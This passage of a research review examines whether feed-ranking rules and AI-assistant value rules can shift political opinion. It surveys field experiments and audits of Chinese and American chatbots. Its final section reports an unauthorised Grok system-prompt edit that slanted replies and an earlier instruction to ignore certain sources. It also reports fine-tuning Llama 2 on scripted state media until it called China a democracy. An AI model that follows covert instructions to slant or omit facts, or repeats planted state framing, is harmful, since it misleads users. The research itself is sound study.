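Being first in the feed rather than in the lower half raised a post's odds of being picked more than being on a topic the participant had named as an interest, which raised them by about 40%. Only a stronger preference mattered more than position, as posts from a forum the participant often visited had about twice the odds of being picked.

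People may still skip political posts placed at the top. Chan and colleagues asked participants why they had passed over a particular post, and of the 84 who wrote in their own reason, 24 said they were tired of politics. Showing how many votes and comments a post had received did not detectably add to the advantage of a high position.

However, a small advantage can grow on a list that responds to clicks. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) began by showing 432 Americans ten articles about the same event in random order. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click. Compounded over nine steps, this made the first article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the tenth.

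In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each person's clicks changed the ranking for those who came later. One version gave everybody the same list and counted only clicks. The other kept separate rankings for the left, centre and right, and gave a large bonus to articles that people said they would like or share. In that version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side. D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure changes in opinion.

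The same feedback could reduce the amount of promotion a government needs to mandate. If a platform pushes an approved clip up a popularity list for an hour, the extra clicks may keep it there after the push ends. This would work for a clip that people want to open once they notice it, but an official speech would probably fall back down the list.

### What the copied platforms leave out

Epstein and Robertson's American participants were unlikely to have firm opinions about Australian politicians. That makes an effect of ranking easier to detect, but also larger than it would be among voters who know the candidates. In the Indian experiment, people less familiar with the candidates changed their preferences more, according to Communications of the ACM. Chinese users have had years to form a view of the Party. The search experiments are therefore a better guide to unfamiliar issues, such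 as the 2023 proposal to punish offensive clothing, than to the government's overall reputation.

Most of the experiments lasted a single sitting. Incerti and colleagues surveyed people immediately after they watched four minutes of video, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* is unusual in testing repeated exposure. On the measure Epstein and Robertson used, the shift grew from 14.3% after one set of biased search results to 22.6% after three. The second and third sets together added less than the first, which suggests diminishing returns, but only about 200 people were in the biased groups.

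Like most people in experiments, participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users, and may also have been more suspicious. Incerti and colleagues had to warn people beforehand that they might see Chinese government content, which could have made them resist the labelled clips. In the search experiments, people stated their voting preference before and after searching, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly.

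Copied platforms also usually exclude competing sources, which can make a large difference. In the 19-country experiment, 32% of people who watched one Chinese and one American video preferred China's political model, compared with 54% of those who watched two Chinese videos. Part of that gap may exist because the first group saw only one Chinese video. But voters in a democracy hear from rival campaigns for months, so a shift produced by a single biased search could easily disappear before they vote. Chinese censors remove much of the opposing material, so an experiment without rival sources is closer to conditions in China than to those in the countries where researchers have run most of these studies.

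## Field experiments that change ranking on real platforms

Field experiments change what people see in their own accounts, for anything from a week to most of a year. They come closer to showing whether a change in ranking still matters months later, in a feed that also carries friends' posts, jokes and sport. A few minutes on a copied app can't show this. None of the main field experiments has promoted a government's approved values, but one promoted posts based on the values they expressed, and others have moved particular kinds of political content up or down.

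### Promoting posts for their values

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five algorithms meant to improve relations between Americans of different parties. They chose three through a competition and picked the other two themselves. The algorithms ran on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, which included a presidential election.

The platforms took no part. Participants installed an extension for the Chrome browser, which worked like this:

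1. When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension intercepted the first batch of posts, usually up to 50.
2. It sent their text to the researchers' server, where software scored each post.
3. The server changed the order and, with some algorithms, removed posts or added new ones.
4. The browser displayed the altered feed, a second or two later than usual.

The control group's posts made the same trip and came back unchanged, so a slower page can't explain any difference between the groups.

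The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much better people feel about their own party and its supporters than about the other side. The researchers measured it with ratings of warmth towards each party's voters and questions about having friends from each party.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and respect | −0.015* |
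| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011* |
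| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

*Not statistically significant.

The scoring resembles an ordinary ranking formula with different inputs. The algorithm that moved toxic posts down started with a post's average score for six good qualities, then subtracted half its score for manipulative rhetoric and half its score for toxicity. A post with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would get 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. The algorithm moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

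All five estimates are decreases, and their pooled estimate is the fall of 0.027 SD. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all five comparisons use the same control group, so a quirk in that group would affect them all. Chance alone would produce a pooled effect this large about one time in forty. But the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and if there were no real effects, chance would produce at least one result this strong among ten independent outcomes about one time in five.

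The 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap in warmth is even less certain. Its margin of error is also about 1.5 degrees, so it just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant.

The algorithms had no detectable effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being and empathy for the other party. Participants also got no better at telling real headlines from false ones, even when the algorithm added news to their feeds. The test was crude, with only five headlines, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that people learn whatever a platform shows them. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

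Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on an index that covered things like learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, much as government-mandated promotion does.

Participants spent less time viewing Facebook and Reddit but about 19 seconds a day more on X, an increase of roughly a tenth. Platforms may therefore be able to promote content for reasons other than engagement without losing much of their audience.

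### What the browser extension missed

The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. The researchers recruited only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but these participants could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones. They averaged about eight and a half active minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. The altered feeds were therefore probably a small part of what they saw on social media.

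If the same changes had reached participants' phones, the effect might have been several times larger. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to exposure, and the experiment can't show whether it does. The extension also left advertisements in place, along with photos and videos without text, so the results are harder to apply to Douyin, where nearly everything is video.

The survey results also depend on fewer people than the full sample of 9,386. At most 5,700 participants completed the survey before the election, and 3,739 completed the one in January. The recruitment notice said that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to improve the user experience and would make "small changes" to what people saw, so participants knew their feeds would be adjusted but had little reason to suspect a political motive.

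### Changes that favour no particular view

Earlier and larger experiments had found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics alter some users' feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. These users saw more political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

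Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, instead reduced the amount of content users saw from sources sharing their politics by about a third. This had no measurable effect on attitudes either. A related experiment that removed reshared posts also had no measurable effect on attitudes, even though reshares had increased the reach of political news.

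Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, switched off personalisation for 2 million users of an Indian video app that the paper calls TipTop. For most of 2023, these users got posts drawn at random from all those available in their language, while 6 million others kept the normal ranking. Kalra focused mainly on "toxic" posts, especially those attacking Muslims, and analysed data on about 232,000 active Hindi-speaking users.

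Random feeds cut the number of toxic posts people viewed by 27% but the number they shared by only 20%, because people became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and could rule out a change as small as 5 percentage points. Using a model fitted to the data, Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. On this account, a new feed does little to change people's tastes.

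Users given random feeds also spent 35% less time on the app. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts cut their use most and reported spending more time on other platforms. A government that filled one app's feeds with material people found dull could expect a similar drop in use. But if it imposed the same rule on every app, as China does, users would gain much less by switching. Approved content also doesn't have to be dull, and a platform can still personalise it.

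Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found similar results using a copied version of YouTube. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they gave people slanted or balanced recommendations and found little effect on their policy opinions.

Most of these experiments were designed to test whether personalised ranking drives people apart, not whether a platform can win them over by promoting one message. A chronological or random feed doesn't push everyone towards the same opinion, and showing people less from their own side moves a liberal's feed to the right and a conservative's to the left. The studies are often taken as evidence that ranking doesn't affect politics, but that claim is broader than what most of them tested.

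### Pushing the feed in one direction

Experiments that change a specific kind of content have found effects more often. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts on X. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted it as hostile if it showed at least four. About one in ten posts in participants' normal feeds met this standard.

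For a week, some participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group. Afterwards, they rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale. Another group saw 23% more hostile posts than its own control group and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. While people were using the feed, anger and sadness fell among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose among those who saw more, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

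Surprisingly, adding a few hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. Extra hostility may have an unusually strong effect, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be close to zero or above four degrees. The group that saw more hostility is the closer parallel to mandated promotion, because the extension added about 11 posts a day to each person's feed. Across the experiment, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

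In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking algorithm (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users could choose between a "For you" feed ranked by the algorithm and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

They also measured amplification directly by collecting posts from both feeds and comparing them. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

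People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and opinions about current events. For example, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. As with Russian television in Ukraine, the content may have mostly persuaded people already inclined to agree with it, though the sample was too small to be sure.

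Moving people the other way, off the algorithmic feed, had no detectable effect. Three times as many people started on that feed as on the other, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal even half as large as the original shift.

This seems to be partly because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Among those newly exposed to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who weren't. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, they would have kept those follows and still seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it.

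Differences between the participants who started on each feed might also explain the asymmetry. Only about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found the asymmetry, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also be unusual in ways that the survey didn't measure.

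The asymmetry matters for China because most users there have had promoted content in their feeds for years. An experiment that removed it for a few weeks might find no effect even if the promotion had already shaped their opinions. For the same reason, the legal right to switch off personalised recommendations may come too late to help someone who has used an app for a decade. But followed accounts probably matter less on Douyin than on X, because so much of what Douyin users see comes from accounts they don't follow.

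### Five months of assigned creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and, without altering anyone's ranking, encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some got creators who talked mainly about politics, while others got lifestyle or entertainment creators who occasionally posted a video about something like climate change or public health. A placebo group got creators who almost never mentioned politics.

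Recommendations alone increased viewing only modestly, so the main results come from people who could also earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or roughly 55 to 75 in all. Those assigned to either kind of progressive creator ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than the placebo group. The difference was clearest around the election.

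Part of that gap exists because the placebo group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes caused this shift by leading people to use social media more when right-leaning content was doing well. However, participants assigned to progressive creators also favoured liberal causes over conservative ones more often when donating, by about 10 percentage points, including when compared with people who had received no encouragement. They were no more likely to vote or protest.

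The creators who rarely discussed politics influenced policy views about as much as the political ones, with far fewer political videos. Participants also trusted them more. This fits the results from the copied TikTok, where influencers improved Americans' opinion of China and state media did not. It also suggests that an official message may persuade viewers more when it comes from a cook or comedian they already like than from a police department.

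But the experiment used paid quizzes to get people's attention, and ranking would have to attract it without payment. People kept watching the progressive creators after the payments stopped, much as the Beijing students kept reading the *New York Times*. Early promotion could have a similar lasting effect if it introduced people to creators they then chose to keep watching.

### Why the results differ

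| Experiment | People and duration | Change in what they saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X; up to six months | More constructive, surprising or reliable posts | Polarisation down 0.027 SD |
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users; three months | Posts in order of time | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook users; three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
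| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 users of a copied YouTube; short sessions | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Little or none |
| Kalra | 2 million users in India, compared with 6 million; nearly eleven months | Random posts; 27% fewer toxic ones | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, less hostility | 727 X users; one week | 91% fewer hostile posts | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
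| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostility | 529 X users; one week | 23% more hostile posts | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 X users; seven weeks | About 20% more conservative posts | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 X users; seven weeks | Only followed accounts, newest first | None detected |
| Chmel and colleagues | 4,716 Americans aged 18–45; five months | 55–75 videos from progressive creators, for those with quizzes | About 0.1 SD more liberal than placebo |

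The clearest pattern is that ranking changes with a political direction tend to have effects, while neutral ones don't. The pattern has exceptions, and with so few experiments it could easily be a coincidence. Other differences between the studies would also produce much the same results.

One difference is the amount of exposure. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, compared with eight and a half active minutes across three platforms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The two teams measured time differently, but a week of heavily altered feeds could plausibly have as much effect as months of lightly altered ones.

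Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Americans have usually held their feelings about the two parties for years, while many had only recently formed an opinion about a criminal investigation or a foreign president. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views of policies and news but none in polarisation or party loyalty. In the experiments in China, state messages also shifted views of particular policies more readily than views of the government.

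Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between ratings of the two parties, while the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone.

Even large experiments can also miss small effects. If a ranking change had a true effect of 0.03 SD, about what the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found, an experiment that split 23,000 people into two equal groups and simply compared them would miss it nearly 40% of the time. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the effect easier to detect, but the null results from Meta's platforms are still compatible with effects that small.

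Small experiments, by contrast, can overestimate small effects. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, an estimate had to be at least about two degrees to be statistically significant, so if the true effect was one degree, a significant estimate would have overstated it.

Timing may also affect the results. Bagchi and colleagues point out that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election, so the comparison feeds may have been milder than usual. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of months, so an experiment lasting a few weeks might reach a different conclusion if it started in a different season.

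### From individual users to a national mandate

These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, whose friends see the same things as before. A government would change everyone's feed, so the effect on a whole country could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the experiments.

The effect of changing ranking for everyone could be larger than an experiment on individual users measures, because people influence each other. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) describes an experiment that hid toxic posts from some users for six weeks, after which those users' own posts became less toxic. Their friends would then have seen less toxicity too. Comparing individual users leaves out this effect on friends, and may also understate the direct effect if some of those friends are in the control group.

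A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose promotion directly moves each person's opinion by 0.03 SD, and each person also moves by half of the average change among the people around them. If only one person gets the altered feed, the change stays at 0.03. If everybody gets it, the average change x has to satisfy:

x = 0.03 + 0.5x

This gives a total effect of x = 0.06, twice the individual effect. If people moved by four-fifths of the average change around them, the total would be 0.15. None of these experiments measured how strongly people influence each other, so the multiplier could be close to one.

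Creators would respond too. Kalra notes that treating 1% of the app's users left creators' incentives unchanged, but a rule covering every user would reward anyone who made approved videos. If 10% of available videos are approved and the platform makes each of them 1.5 times as likely to appear, they take up about 14% of the average feed. If creators then raise the approved share of available videos to 20%, those videos take up about 27% of the feed under the same ranking rule. China's official accounts already supply a great deal of such material, so the response there would have to come mainly from ordinary creators.

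However, more approved videos do not necessarily lead to more persuasion. Creators who want the extra traffic could add a patriotic caption to almost any video, and viewers might learn to swipe past such videos.

Platforms might also comply without changing much of what people see. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined ranking changes that Facebook made for all its users, including one in 2021 meant to reduce the visibility of political news. The estimated effect on the amount of political content in people's feeds was less than 1% over periods of up to four years. A policy with so small an effect on feeds is unlikely to change users' views. However, the researchers had to predict what would have happened without the changes, so other events could have masked an effect.

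Distrust is the strongest reason to expect a smaller effect. Kalra's users didn't know they were in an experiment, and Stray and colleagues' participants had agreed to small changes by a university. Chinese users may know that the state tells platforms what to promote, and could discount that content. In the search experiments, warnings about bias greatly reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

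People can discount promotion only if they notice or suspect it, and most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants did not notice when software rearranged their feeds. Distrust should therefore protect people better from pinned slogans than from a video about a helpful stranger that is ranked slightly higher. For such subtle promotion, the experiments on individuals may well underestimate the effect of a national policy, at least on issues where people haven't made up their minds. The experiments give no comparable reason to expect a large change in opinions of the government itself, which none of them tried to produce.

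Open platforms are making better experiments possible. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms such as Bluesky let outsiders build working feeds and moderation tools, so researchers don't need a company's permission or a browser extension. In one such experiment, 2,000 Bluesky users each spent eight weeks on one of three custom-built feeds during the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026).

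Researchers could use the same tools to assign whole groups of connected users to one feed, which would capture some of the influence of friends. The response of creators would be harder to measure, because they make videos for a national audience and would respond only if a large part of that audience got the new ranking. A government could help by introducing a promotion rule in some provinces before others, as China did with its textbooks. But China's 2022 algorithm rules took effect nationwide on the same day, leaving no province for comparison.

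## State value rules for AI assistants and audits of their answers

A ranking rule can only rearrange existing material, but AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and China's DeepSeek write a new answer to each question. A government that controls an assistant's values can therefore affect the wording of its answers as well as the choice of facts. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next.

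### How values get into an answer

| Where values enter | How it works | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model picks up the facts, phrases and opinions that are common in its text | Very little, except by asking the same question in several languages |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers | Refusals and stock phrases, but not a general slant |
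| System prompt | The assistant receives standing instructions with every conversation | The instructions, if the developer publishes them or the assistant reveals them |
| Filters | Separate software blocks certain questions or answers | A warning, or an answer that disappears |
| Retrieved sources | The assistant searches the web and bases its answer on the results | The sources it cites, but not those missing from the search |

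Filters can be obvious to users. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe testing Chinese assistants by hand. Ernie Bot, the assistant from the search company Baidu, responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

A filter or system prompt affects only the service that uses it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that values a model absorbs in training stay with it wherever it is used. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a company abroad could build a product on one and pass on its political restrictions without knowing it.

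### One changed instruction

The system prompt is the easiest of these to change, because nobody has to retrain the model. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and within hours this one edit had altered replies across X.

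xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of every change and monitor its answers around the clock. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use.

Users noticed this change because the replies were so out of place. An instruction to omit certain facts is harder to spot. In February 2025, Grok's prompt had briefly included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found out because its replies disclosed the instruction.

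### China's rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", in ETO AGORA's translation. The official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The article also bans content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or anything that harms the nation's image.

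An April 2023 draft said that generated content should "embody" these values (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Read literally, that would have covered all generated content, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Under the final wording, a company can argue that it upholds the values by avoiding banned content. The measures also encourage positive and uplifting content, but unlike the 2022 ranking rules, they impose no duty to spread "positive energy".

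Services that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before release. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed the filing in 2024. In a campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator also had companies change their models to restrict politically sensitive content.

A national standard in force since November 2025 describes how to test a model. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Its suggested method has three parts:

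1. **Safe answers.** The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.
2. **Required refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
3. **Required answers.** The model may refuse no more than 5% of another sample of at least 300. The questions in this group cover subjects such as China's political system, history, image and heroic martyrs.

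The standard defines violations of core socialist values as a list of banned content, including inciting separatism and harming the national image, so an answer can pass without mentioning the values. But the last part of the test may still encourage favourable answers. It lets a model refuse only 15 of 300 questions about subjects like China's political system, and praise is a safe way to answer the others without harming the national image.

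The standard also bars developers from using a source as training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. A foreign newspaper could be excluded entirely because of a small share of its articles. However, the standard is formally only a recommendation, and CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

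Newer rules deal with assistants that imitate a human personality and form a continuing emotional relationship with the user. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 8 bans content that violates core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The regulator had also taken an interest in what these systems learn from. Its December 2025 draft required training data consistent with core socialist values, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

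A ban on certain content doesn't require an AI companion to try to influence its users, though one that someone confides in every day could be well placed to do so.

### The American purchasing rule

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

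The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, including information about system prompts, but the order tells the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over the model itself.

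A developer that rejects these terms loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, whereas a developer that fails China's security assessment can't lawfully offer the service to the public. The American order also restricts what developers' answers can contain, without giving them a list of approved ideas to spread.

The government still decides what counts as neutral, and the order's main example of an ideological "dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion. Government contracts can also be large, such as those worth up to $200 million each that the Defense Department awarded to four leading developers in July 2025. A company that wants such work may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate federal version. The condition would then affect ordinary users too.

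### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, says that an assistant must never steer users to pursue its own agenda. Such steering can include selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should give balanced information and use neutral wording on contested political questions, and should generally not volunteer its own opinions on them. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to produce one-sided arguments for debate practice.

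The companies wrote these rules themselves, and outsiders can check them only by testing the models' answers. Anthropic reported a score of 94% on its own test of even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026). The test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides of American politics and compares how well it handles them. A model could score well on this test and still describe China's leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English.

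### Refusals

An assistant can refuse a question, omit important facts or actively present the official view. Most audits have measured refusals and omissions, but only actively presenting the official view counts as promotion.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question in 100 separate conversations where possible. The questions concerned events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports and the subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

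The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. The ChatGLM version was also released before the 2023 measures took effect, which is consistent with regulation having increased refusals. But ChatGLM came from a university, and one model is too few to show that regulation was the cause. Seven of the nine models date from 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The Chinese assistant Kimi gave a practical plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but declined and pointed the user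 to official channels when the city was Chinese.

American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries, so the higher refusal rate for China is not limited to Chinese models.

The Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to express a pro-government opinion, but 53.7% of requests to mobilise people behind one. This pattern looks more like censorship than promotion of the Party, because a company trying to promote the Party would be unlikely to refuse to help its supporters organise. Censorship in China has often targeted collective action more than criticism.

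The models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only open refusals would miss these answers.

High refusal rates also occur outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 audit of answers about political figures, found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. By the paper's own account, its count of refusals includes some claims not to know who the person is, and these may be honest.

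### Omissions and false answers

Pan and Xu also counted answers that failed to convey the key facts. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the American models in the study. But the rate was only about 8% for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM.

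A model may also omit a fact because it lacks the information. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, mostly on politically sensitive subjects. Almost 85% of the answers omitted or misstated an expected fact, and the two models from outside China did slightly worse than the seven Chinese ones. A missing fact is therefore poor evidence of censorship unless the omissions follow a political pattern.

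*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model tested, including Western ones. The tests used software that could tell censored Chinese text from uncensored text with 91% accuracy.

### Answers that favour the state

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring promotion. They recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", which means answers that advance the Chinese government's account of a subject. For example, one model described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade conveying "grandeur and national pride", and another called a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

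Among four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, such framing became much more common:

| Model | Refused | Favoured the official account | Typical answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Much of this framing replaces a sensitive description with a harmless one rather than offering praise. Open endorsement appeared in 47% of the state-aligned answers from the oldest model and 75% of those from the newest. It therefore rose from about 2% to about 25% of all answers.

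Longer answers have more room for a slanted phrase, which may explain part of the rise. Length can't easily explain the last step, when answers got slightly shorter but framing still increased. The models also differ in size and design, so the trend doesn't show that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with slanted answers. Refusals haven't disappeared from Chinese assistants generally. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a refusal rate of 86.1%, although describing a photograph is a different task from helping with a petition.

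Two language models judged the answers, and three human experts checked a sample of 200. The experts often disagreed about framing. By majority vote, they flagged about twice as many answers as the main judge, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

The language of the question affected the answers of all nine models. Overall, 16% of answers to questions in Chinese favoured the official account, compared with 6% of answers to questions in English. The Chinese models favoured it more often than the others did, but the two judges disagreed on how much more (3.2 times as often versus 1.6 times), and only two of the nine models were not Chinese.

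A model made outside China could learn the Chinese state's official account from its training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages matching articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection. The share was almost 24% among documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still keep most of them.

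Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democratic country.

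This is good evidence that state media can change a model's answers. It doesn't show how much state media has changed the answers of any commercial model, because developers don't disclose their full training data, and a few thousand articles added at the end of training may have a larger effect than the same articles mixed in from the start.

The commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. The difference also appeared with questions from real users.

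The 75.3% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not by how much, so both answers in a pair could be critical. Chinese writers may also be more favourable to their government than English-language writers for reasons unrelated to state media. But Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within that country. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government.

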